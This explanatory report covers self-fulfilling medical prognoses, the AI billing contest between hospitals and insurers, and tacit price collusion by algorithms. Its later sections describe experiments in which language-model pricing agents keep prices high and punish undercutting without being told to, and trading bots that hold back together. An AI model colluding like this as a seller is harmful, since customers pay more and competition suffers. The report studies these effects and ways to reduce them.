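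Early limits on treatment probably explain only part of the gap. The study excluded 148 patients with early do-not-resuscitate orders, who were older and less conscious. Morgenstern and colleagues compared patients with the same score, but that does not adjust for anything the score leaves out. Care had also improved since researchers developed the score. *The intracerebral hemorrhage score a self fulfilling prophecy* found death rates of 49% among patients who scored three points and 71% among those who scored four in another group, even though doctors had withdrawn care from more than half of those who died. Death rates can evidently fall well below the score's predictions while doctors still withdraw care early.

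Doctors withdraw treatment more often from patients with higher scores. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Massad, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,426 patients in Florida. Doctors withdrew life support from 12.7% of patients with up to two points, 58.3% of those with three or four, and 72.8% of those with five or six. They had withdrawn it from 73.1% of the patients who died in hospital. This pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling forecast, but a high score also indicates a severe bleed, and doctors would probably withdraw treatment from many of these patients even if the score did not exist. The study's registry also lacks information on what the patients wanted.

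Doctors face a similar decision about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one centre in which doctors had withdrawn life support or might have limited treatment. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. In 15.9%, every expert who reviewed the case thought so. These figures are based on opinions about what might have happened, and they depend heavily on the low threshold. All the reviewers saw a chance of at least 10% in only 18 cases.

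*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains why better evidence is hard to get. If doctors withdraw life support because of a mistaken forecast, the patient dies and nobody can discover the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that even a correct forecast can be self-fulfilling, because withdrawal may cause the death of someone who would have died anyway.

*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that kept some patients on life support despite a poor forecast and saw no unexpected late recoveries. Its doctors combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days, so the result is weak evidence about decisions made in the first two days. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting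 at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury.

### Better forecasts and better decisions

The theorems of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a much simpler situation than most hospitals face. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model arrives, they know more than one fact about each patient, and they don't always follow a threshold. How often harmful models pass the usual tests in practice is therefore unknown. The comparison with treating everyone is also unfair to a hospital that is short of ECMO machines. If it denies one patient ECMO, another patient can use the machine, and the total effect depends on how much each would have benefited from it.

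A more basic limit of the radiotherapy example is that its test scored forecasts, not decisions. In the traffic examples, the app did find each driver the fastest route, but here the rule makes the wrong choice for the patients it affects. An evaluation that measured how much treatment benefits each patient would have exposed this. The example is therefore a reason not to judge decisions by forecast accuracy, but it isn't evidence that an AI that chose the right treatment for each patient would make a health service worse.

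Researchers can build models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Such models need data from large randomised trials, or records complete enough to explain why doctors treated some patients and not others. They are also hard to check. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) acknowledges that its main tests assumed the estimated treatment effects were correct, which is part of what a test should establish. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial like the one in the veterans' hospitals, but one that randomises caregivers instead of sites.

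Even a tool that estimates effects correctly helps only if people act on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool recommending the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

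## AI note-taking and the contest between hospitals and insurers

More doctors are using AI to write up their consultations. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress. The tools save time but also tend to raise what hospitals and doctors charge. Insurers have responded with their own software and rules, so each side now spends money partly to offset the effects of the other's spending.

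### From conversation to payment

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a summary, which the clinician should check before it goes into the patient's record. A medical coder then reads the record and gives each diagnosis and service a standard code for the insurance claim. Many coders use software that suggests codes, and newer tools can assign them without a human coder.

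How codes affect payment depends on the contract. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) describe the main American arrangements in *Policy brief*. An insurer usually pays more for an office visit if the notes justify a higher level of complexity. It pays for a hospital stay according to the patient's diagnosis group, and a complication or second illness on the record can move the stay into a more expensive group. The US government pays Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans covering mainly older people, more for members with more recorded illnesses.

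Suppose a doctor treats a woman for pneumonia and takes her diabetes and weak kidneys into account when choosing the drug. The doctor is in a hurry and writes down only the pneumonia. An AI scribe would also note the other two conditions, because they came up in the conversation. The woman gets the same drug either way and the fuller note is more accurate, but the bill may be higher.

Dai and colleagues report that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how complex a decision was. Some of the extra billing therefore corrects earlier underpayment, but some may be upcoding (billing for more than the facts support), which looks the same on a claim.

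### Time saved and visits added

GAO cites a study in which AI scribes cut documentation time by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. That helps clinicians, who work an average of 57 hours a week, seven of them on administration. Dai and colleagues report that independent evaluations have also found less mental strain and burnout.

The most careful evidence on billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) uses UCSF records of outpatient visits from January 2023 to April 2025. It compares billing changes for 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with changes over the same weeks for 867 who did not. This difference-in-differences design removes fixed differences between physicians and trends that affect everyone. Billing had followed similar paths in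 the two groups before adoption, which makes the comparison more believable.

The study measures billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that US payers use to price medical work. Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. They saw 0.80 more patients a week (0.05 to 1.56) and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (0.02 to 0.07). Insurers did not deny their claims more often.

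Most of that increase probably came from seeing more patients rather than from upcoding. By a rough count, the physicians in the sample averaged about ten visits a week, so an extra 0.04 RVUs per visit adds only 0.4 RVUs a week, less than a quarter of the increase. UCSF had not asked scribe users to see more people, but some apparently filled the time they saved with extra appointments, much as easier driving leads to extra trips. Patients gain from this, but clinicians get less of their evening back.

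Physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so those who used one may have differed from those who didn't in ways that changed over time. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the extra RVUs reflected more care, more accurate codes or upcoding. The design also cancels out any effect common to both groups. If an insurer responded to scribes by lowering its rates for every UCSF physician, the estimate would stay the same while the hospital's income fell.

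Vendors advertise much larger gains. One claims an extra $13,000 per clinician a year, more than four times the UCSF figure.

A nationwide University of Minnesota study should show how typical UCSF is. It uses Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted AI scribes, and it will separate spending on additional visits from spending due to more intensive coding. The researchers plan to finish it in December 2026 (McDill, 2026, *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*).

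### The insurers' estimate of $2.3 billion

The best-known cost figure, at least $2.3 billion, comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers. It combines about $663 million for hospital stays with at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The association says only that this money "may be tied" to coding with AI.

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, set out the inpatient part of the work, which the association's data partner carried out. They looked at the share of hospital stays coded as complex, meaning that the patient had a complication or another illness that raises the payment. Between spring 2022 and early 2025, this share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the steepest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others. (Choosing hospitals for their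 steep increase guarantees that the first group will stand out, so the gap proves little by itself.)

At hospitals where codes for anaemia after blood loss grew most, the share of maternity stays with that code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Women with milder anaemia may not need a transfusion, so better recording could explain part of the difference. But when one insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system whose use of the code had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5%, it found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. The audit is good evidence of wrong codes at that hospital system, but the system was an extreme case and the insurer had money at stake.

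None of this establishes that AI caused the increase. Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) notes that the research did not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, surveys and press releases in which hospitals announced new software. They also cite studies that found the same upward drift in hospital coding between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI. BCBSA's closest evidence of a direct link is a single case in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, in which one hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at others in the state.

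Another weakness is that the method could overstate the effect of coding. Wennberg and colleagues calculated what hospital stays would have cost if the mix of complex and ordinary cases had stayed at its 2022–23 level, and they attributed the difference from the actual cost to coding. If patients really became sicker, that difference includes the added cost of their illness.

A newer analysis by the association puts the increase in costs at $942 million over two years, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" in the increase but considered upcoding more likely, according to *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026). GAO considers the effect on health spending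 uncertain. It adds that some AI scribes do not keep recordings or transcripts, which makes it hard to check a note against what the patient said.

### The hospitals' case

Hospitals say they are treating sicker people and describing them more accurately. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists several reasons patients are sicker, including an ageing population, more chronic disease, and the move of simpler treatments out of hospitals, which leaves hospitals with the harder cases. Changes to the coding rules have also affected measures of how sick patients are. The association reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of this kind, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024.

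That index can't settle the argument, because hospitals calculate it from the disputed diagnosis groups. If they start coding the same patients as more complex, the index rises. Ageing is also a poor explanation for a threefold increase in anaemia codes among women giving birth.

The claim about past under-billing is stronger. Hospitals with the steepest increases had started below the rest, both for complex stays (46.8% against 51.2%) and for anaemia (4.0% against 7.9%), which is consistent with their having left diagnoses out. But they ended above the rest on both measures, at 59.8% against 55.4% for complex stays and 12.3% against 8.2% for anaemia. The most likely explanation is a mixture of corrected and excessive coding, but claims data alone can't show how much there was of each. An independent audit of patient records at randomly chosen hospitals would help far more than another estimate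 from either side.

The AHA accuses insurers of upcoding too. It cites an estimate from Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, which earn more when their members look sicker.

### How insurers push back

Cigna, a large US insurer, announced that from 1 October 2025 it would pay for some office visits billed at the two highest levels of complexity as if they were one level lower, which doctors call downcoding. Pierce (2025), in *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*, reports that the policy targets physicians who consistently bill at higher levels than their peers, and that Cigna expected it to affect fewer than 3% of providers. A physician can ask to leave the programme after appealing five decisions and showing that at least 80% of the bills were right. At the time, physicians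 had to fax the supporting documents.

Cantrell (2025), in *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, says that Cigna paused its downcoding policy in California, but *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy*, from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), describes a temporary pause without limiting it to one state.

A rule that compares doctors with their peers can penalize honest users of scribes. If most doctors leave things out of their notes, one with complete notes will look like an outlier and may lose money. Once every doctor has a scribe, nobody stands out, and insurers have more reason to cut rates for everyone. Dai and colleagues expect these cuts when contracts are renewed. A doctor who adopts late could then miss the temporary gain and still receive the lower rates, so even reluctant doctors have a reason to buy a scribe now.

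The contest extends to prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded from a workshop with insurers and providers that AI has led to more back-and-forth over approvals and more intensive coding. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said that good data did not yet exist for 2025, when AI scribes spread widely.

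### A game between one hospital and one insurer

A small invented game shows why both sides keep buying such tools. A hospital and an insurer can each buy one for a price of 1. A tool moves 3 from the other side to its owner, unless the other side has a tool as well, in which case no money moves. Each cell gives the hospital's result and then the insurer's:

| | Insurer has no tool | Insurer has a tool |
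|---|---|---|
| **Hospital has no tool** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **Hospital has a tool** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If the insurer has no tool, the hospital gains 2 by buying one. If the insurer has one, buying still leaves the hospital 2 better off, because it loses 1 instead of 3. The insurer faces the same payoffs, so both buy. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both would be better off if neither bought, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

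A hospital that tests its tool will correctly find a benefit of 2, whether or not the insurer has already responded. Yet their combined total falls from 0 to −2. The hospital gains 2 by buying the tool but imposes an externality of 3 on the insurer, which lowers the total by 1. The insurer then spends 1 to recover money that had only been transferred to the hospital, which lowers the total by another 1.

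Lowering the price of the tools can increase the two sides' combined loss before further cuts reduce it. At a price of 3.1, neither side buys and neither loses anything. At 2.9, both buy and together lose 5.8. Further price cuts shrink that loss, which would reach zero if the tools were free. One company already offers American doctors a free scribe, as Dai and colleagues note, but the staff who write and answer appeals still cost money.

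So far the game has counted only the scribe's effect on the contest between the hospital and the insurer. Let b be its benefit to clinicians, in saved time and less exhaustion. With both tools in use, the combined result for the hospital and insurer is b − 2, so the system gains if b is more than 2. If the hospital counts its clinicians' benefit as its own, its result is b − 1, so it gains if b is more than 1. When b is between 1 and 2, the hospital is better off even though the hospital and insurer together are worse off.

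If the 3 represents the $3,044 a year at UCSF, the two tools together cost about $2,030. A physician with 3,000 visits a year whose scribe saves two minutes on each gets back 100 hours. That time covers the cost of both tools if each hour is worth more than about $20. The ratio of price to transfer is invented and this estimate leaves out appeals, but it suggests that scribes could easily do more good than the contest does harm.

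Real contests are also less evenly matched. The association's data suggest that hospitals are winning, but *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that hospitals believe the opposite. If one side wins, people outside the contest bear part of the other's loss. Higher payments to hospitals eventually raise premiums for employers and workers, and patients often pay a share of each bill.

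### Does healthcare AI matter only when it changes incentives?

Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, offers a general explanation for why AI often helps individual users without transforming a health service. The paper's example is a hospital where each ward can announce a free bed or keep quiet. Announcing the bed helps patients move through the hospital, but it brings the ward more work and risk. If the other wards keep quiet, a single ward that announces its beds barely improves the flow. Each ward then does best by keeping quiet, even if all of them would prefer that everyone announced their beds.

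Ercole distinguishes AI that reduces effort, AI that makes behaviour visible, and AI tied to a change in who bears the risk. To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose that announcing a free bed places a burden of 5 on a ward and returns a benefit of 1 through better patient flow, for a net burden of 4, while keeping quiet places a burden of 2.

| Change | Net cost of announcing | Cost of keeping quiet | Ward's best choice |
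|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 2 | Keep quiet |
| AI saves 1 unit of paperwork either way | 3 | 1 | Keep quiet |
| AI creates a 25% chance of a penalty of 4 for keeping quiet | 4 | 3 | Keep quiet |
| The hospital commits staff in advance who take on 3 of the 5 | 1 | 2 | Announce |

Reducing effort changes the ward's choice only if it reduces the effort of announcing by at least 2 more than the effort of keeping quiet. (The paper's printed inequality subtracts the saved effort from the ward's payoff instead of adding it, but the conclusion in words is right.) A penalty works only if its expected size is large enough. Ercole therefore concludes that only a change in who bears the risk can reliably shift behaviour, and acknowledges that such systems are not yet common in healthcare. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on data.

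Ercole lists AI scribes among the tools that reduce effort, so they should make work easier without changing how the system behaves. But when physicians at UCSF got scribes, they saw more patients and billed more per visit, even though payment rules had not changed. The paper's own exception explains this. A full note already paid better than a brief one but took longer to write, and a scribe removes most of the difference in time. One could defend the claim that reducing effort doesn't change the system's behavior by counting saved effort as a change in incentives, but then almost any useful tool changes incentives and the claim rules out very little. The time clinicians save also benefits the system, whether or not anyone's strategy changes.

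Ercole's argument is much stronger as an account of the contest over payment. A better scribe won't end that contest, because each side buys a tool whenever it can shift more money than it costs. If payments depended less on wording, so that a tool could shift only 0.5 instead of 3, neither side would buy one for that purpose. The hospital would still want a scribe if b were more than 1, and the total would be b − 1 instead of b − 2.

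Wennberg and colleagues propose tying the severity on a claim to objective clinical signs and the treatment given. But tying payment to treatment could reward hospitals for transfusions that patients don't need. Dai and colleagues would have regulators make the criteria for downcoding public and open to appeal, and have insurers aim their audits at unjustified codes instead of complete notes. That would protect doctors whose notes are accurate, but hospitals and insurers would still have much of their reason to keep buying AI tools.

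## Software that sets prices and trades shares

In the billing contest, hospitals and insurers use software against each other, but when competing shops let software set their prices, the programs may stop competing, which helps every shop at the expense of its customers. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without any agreement. A price that is better for the seller is usually worse for the buyer, so in this field one always has to ask whom a decision benefits.

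### Why two shops may not undercut each other

Suppose two shops sell the same battery, which costs each of them $10. Every week 100 customers each buy one from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices are in whole dollars, and nobody will pay more than $20.

| Prices | Weekly profit of each shop | Customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | $500 and $500 | $2,000 |
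| One charges $19, the other $20 | $900 and $0 | $1,900 |
| Both charge $11 | $50 and $50 | $1,100 |

If the shops competed for a single week, each would undercut the other until the price was about $11. This price is a Nash equilibrium because a shop that cut its price to $10 would earn nothing, and a shop that raised its price would lose every customer.

But the shops compete again every week. Suppose each expects a price cut to start a price war that leaves both charging $11 from then on. A shop that cuts its price to $19 earns $400 more in the first week and $450 less in every later week than if it had left its price alone. After two weeks it has earned $950 instead of $1,000.

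Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition. Let C be the profit when both prices are high, D the one-off profit from undercutting, and N the profit in a price war. Let δ be the value a shop puts on a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. Undercutting does not pay if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

Here the threshold is 400/850, or about 0.47, so even quite impatient shops would keep the price at $20. If a rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the denominator becomes D − C + ρ(C − N). If the rival notices one cut in ten, the threshold rises to 0.90. More competitors also make high prices harder to sustain. Five shops charging $20 would earn $200 each, but a shop that undercut the others would still earn $900, so the threshold would be 0.80.

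The shops don't need to agree to do this; they only have to expect that a price cut will provoke a response. Together they earn $900 a week more than they would at $11, which is purely a transfer from customers as long as all 100 still buy. If the higher price made some customers go without, they would lose a benefit that no shop gained.

With the rival's price fixed at $20, the best price is $19, so an evaluation that scores each decision separately would count $20 as a mistake. Yet software that charges $20 every week earns its owner more than software that passes the evaluation.

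### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

The first simulations used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. The program keeps a table with a value, Q, for each price p it could charge in each situation s, such as last week's two prices. After every round it updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation]

The number α sets how far the latest result replaces what the program learned before. At first the program often tries prices at random, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest value. Because each value includes what the next situation is worth, the program can learn that a price cut leads to bad weeks.

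*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes the best-known result. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market, and prices settled above the competitive level. The programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Researchers still dispute what this means. Some of the studies Lee cites show that prices can also end up high without any punishment, because the programs stop experimenting too early. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), a blog post on a report in *Quanta Magazine*, describes newer theoretical work in which a large class of simple strategies leads to high prices without threats. This is a problem for regulators, who traditionally look for evidence of explicit collusion.

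Other learning methods mostly end up competing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard methods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One method, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices.

Slow learning limits the practical danger. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs until the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 270 years to complete that many rounds, although it could train the software in a simulation first.

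### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training, because the text it learned from already contains a good deal about prices and competition. Fish and co-authors were the first to test language models as competing sellers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment. Two copies of GPT-4 each ran a firm for 300 rounds. In every round, each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, profits and notes, but not the formula that linked prices to demand.

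Fish and co-authors compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and noted that undercutting the competitor could increase sales. Neither mentioned collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets, and profits under the first were close to those of a monopoly.

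The models often wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and co-authors reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced the notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and ran the market again from there. The models then set higher prices, which is much better evidence than the notes alone that this worry affected what customers paid.

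Garra's replication with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found a weaker effect. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% went above the monopoly price. With the second set, the average price was below the competitive level. Using a language model therefore does not always lead to high prices, and a single sentence in the instructions can make a large difference.

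### How deployment changes the price

Bichler and colleagues show that the instructions are only part of the explanation. They gave language models the same pricing task in different technical setups. In one, the model sets a new price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. In another, it plans only every 25 rounds. It sees a summary of its own results but not the rival's prices, and sets the probabilities the system uses to draw each round's price.

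When both sellers used the full-history arrangement, prices stayed high and customers kept 15% of the total benefit from trade. When both used the summary arrangement, prices fell to about the competitive level and customers kept 95%. The products in this market were identical and the total benefit was fixed, so sellers gained whatever customers lost. In a second market, where products differed, high prices also drove buyers away. The full-history arrangement destroyed 12.9% of the benefit available under competition in that market, while a version of the summary arrangement destroyed 0.8%.

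The researchers changed one feature at a time in the second market to find out which mattered. Having the model choose probabilities instead of a price made almost no difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. This fits the battery example, where a seller must notice price cuts to punish them. Each version had only five runs, and these varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

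One run shows how quickly a language model can reach a high price. Its rival followed a fixed rule, raising its price by one step after a round with sales and lowering it by one step after a round without any. From the third round on, the model charged the same price as its rival. The two sellers split the customers, so the rival made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and the model did the same. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there.

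A company that tests such software before its competitors have it may get quite different results. Against four standard learning methods, the summary arrangement earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting rivals that were slow to adjust. Customers kept 72–84% of the benefit. The company could truthfully report higher profits from charging less than its rival, but its trial could not show what would happen once the rival bought a language model too.

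### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. According to Lee's summary, in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose where both had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

One would expect this pattern if high prices depend on both programs responding to each other. A trial that gave the software to only one station in each pair would therefore miss the effect.

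Stations choose whether to buy software, so places where both stations bought it may differ in other ways. The study also predates sellers run by language models. Other field evidence complicates the claim that one adopter is harmless. Lee cites research finding that when some sellers have faster pricing technology than others, prices rise for all sellers. A slow seller may have little reason to cut its price if a faster rival can match the cut at once.

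### Markets with more sellers

Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices are fragile in realistic markets. They ran markets of two to five sellers, all using the same open-source language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. They told every seller to value next round's profit at 95% of this round's. Each run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if all the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

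The published results compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In the market they used, however, the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The last column of the table makes the comparison with those lower prices:

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average final price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
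|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The corrected figures weaken the reassuring conclusion. Relative to the competitive level, four sellers raise prices about as much as two do, and even five charge well above it. Three sellers end up charging $2.00, exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge.

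The time to settle also needs careful interpretation, because the rule detects similar prices, whether high or low. Two sellers told to care only about the current round also met it, at the competitive price. The rule is stricter for five sellers than for two, since a single outlier is enough to break it. Five sellers probably failed to settle because they had trouble finding a common price. Impatience cannot explain the failure, because Lee's profit figures for four sellers in the same kind of market give a threshold for δ of only about 0.54, far below the 0.95 in the instructions.

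Differences between two sellers also lowered prices. When one seller optimized only for the current round, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. They were 7% above it when one seller had no access to the other's past prices, and 2% to 8% above it when one seller was a Q-learning program. But pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the smaller model came to follow the large one's price.

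Even these results may depend on the model. With the newer GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged $2.31, 57% above the competitive price and more than a monopolist would charge. Prices were still 42% above the competitive price when one seller lacked data about the other.

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, and two patient sellers charged only $1.04, barely more than the product cost them. In Garra's experiments, a similar warning lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected damages that grew with the overcharge worked better, and adding an active new competitor worked best. Even where warnings work, they are a weak remedy because the seller has to add them, and a company has little reason to add one that reduces its profits.

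### Sellers that use different models

Lee tested whether prices stay high when competitors buy their software from different companies. The experiment used the cheapest models from four providers, with as little reasoning as each allowed, in markets of four sellers. Each combination ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

| Models running the four sellers | Average final price | Share of the possible extra profit that sellers captured |
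|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. On average, the mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit and the single-model markets 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining Gemini and Claude produced more profit than either model did alone. The market with one of each model was much closer to competition, but Lee compared seven mixtures, so this result could also be due to chance.

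The figure for GPT is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. Sellers earned less than they would have under competition, and customers still paid more. Something similar happened in four of the 20 Gemini markets, where all four sellers stayed at their starting price of $3.00. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half its competitive profit. These decisions were bad for sellers and customers alike, so they should not count as successful collusion.

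In the mixed markets, the seller that kept prices up gained the least from doing so. Gemini started and ended with the highest prices, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When a seller buys software that keeps prices up, its competitors therefore benefit, and both its customers and theirs pay more. A fine on only the seller that raised prices would miss the sellers that profited most.

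Bichler and colleagues saw the same division in single runs with two sellers. A model with the full history stayed at the highest allowed price, while its rival matched that price two-thirds of the time and priced one step lower otherwise. The rival took 66% of the profit, and customers paid nearly the monopoly price throughout. In other runs, three sellers using the full-history arrangement kept undercutting one another, while four settled at the maximum price. This is the opposite of what Keppo and colleagues' results would suggest, but each case was run only once, so the result may be due to chance.

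### Traders that hold back

On a stock market, traders with better information profit by buying shares that are worth more than their price. As they buy, the price rises towards the true value, which shrinks their profit but makes the price more accurate for everybody else. Such traders collude by buying fewer shares than they would if they were competing.

In an invented example, a share trades at $100 but is worth $112. Two traders know this, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

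| Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit of each trader | Share of the $12 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Nash equilibrium) | $108 | $16,000 | Two-thirds |
| 3,000 (cartel) | $106 | $18,000 | Half |

Each trader earns $2,000 more when both hold back. But a trader who expects the other to buy 3,000 can raise its profit to $20,250 by buying 4,500, so holding back is unstable in a single round, just as a price of $20 is for the battery shops.

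In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a much more detailed version of this market. Two Q-learning traders see an asset's current value, along with its previous price and value, and choose how much to buy or sell. Other investors don't know the current value. Some buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, whatever the news. Others, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. A market maker sets the price from the total orders, without knowing who placed them.

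In both calm and noisy markets, the programs learned to compete less aggressively and earned more than they would have under normal competition. They did this in two quite different ways.

The programs learned something like the battery shops' price war when there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news. If a price moved unusually far, both programs traded aggressively for a round or two as punishment, and profits fell. Both then went back to holding back. When the researchers forced one program to trade more than usual, the other joined in the aggressive trading. When they hid the last price from both programs, the extra profit disappeared. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

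In noisy markets, the same forced deviation produced no reaction. The programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Random trading can push the price the wrong way and turn a good large order into a heavy loss. The program then rates large orders as bad and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the rating. If a large order gets lucky instead, the program repeats it, and further results correct the overly high rating. Both programs therefore end up too cautious, and their shared caution makes both profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

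In this second case, better individual learning would help the market. Programs that gave less weight to their latest result (a lower α) judged large orders more accurately and earned less extra profit. One trader can gain by switching to a more accurate program while the other keeps a crude one. Yet when the researchers let the programs choose α, both could settle on crude settings, which earned them more combined profit.

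More competition does not always help either. When the number of traders rose from two to nine, the extra profit, relative to what a cartel could earn, eventually shrank in calm markets but grew in noisy ones. A regulator who encouraged more firms to trade would help only if the programs were holding back to avoid punishment.

### Who pays, and how much

In the calm market, each program earned about 54 units, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. In a noisy market, the programs earned the same, while those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. With still more noise, those investors gained 16 and the noise traders lost 125.

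Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because well-informed traders profit from poorly informed ones. In the calm market, the programs' profits were only about 10% higher than under competition. By that measure, roughly 5 of each program's 54 units came from holding back. The 10% increase is close to the 12.5% that a perfect cartel gains in the example above.

Dou and colleagues report that prices also reflect the asset's true value less well, and that other people's orders move the price more. In the invented example, when the two programs hold back, half of the $12 gap remains instead of a third. Less accurate prices can harm those who never trade with the programs, such as a company that relies on its share price when deciding whether to raise money. The simulations do not measure that harm.

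These results also give little indication of how common the problem is. The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, and Dou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, by Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), simulated more advanced learning programs in a market with realistic patterns of returns. Those programs behaved broadly like fully informed, rational traders, although they fell short of that standard in some conditions.

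### Is this just how markets work?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, while Dou and colleagues say that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Brown counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages.

Bichler and colleagues reasonably avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because it has a particular meaning in law. Such language can mislead, as when Fortune (2025) reported that trading bots form "price-fixing cartels". "Collusion" fits especially badly in the noisy markets, where the programs do not respond to each other and have merely learned the wrong lesson from bad luck.

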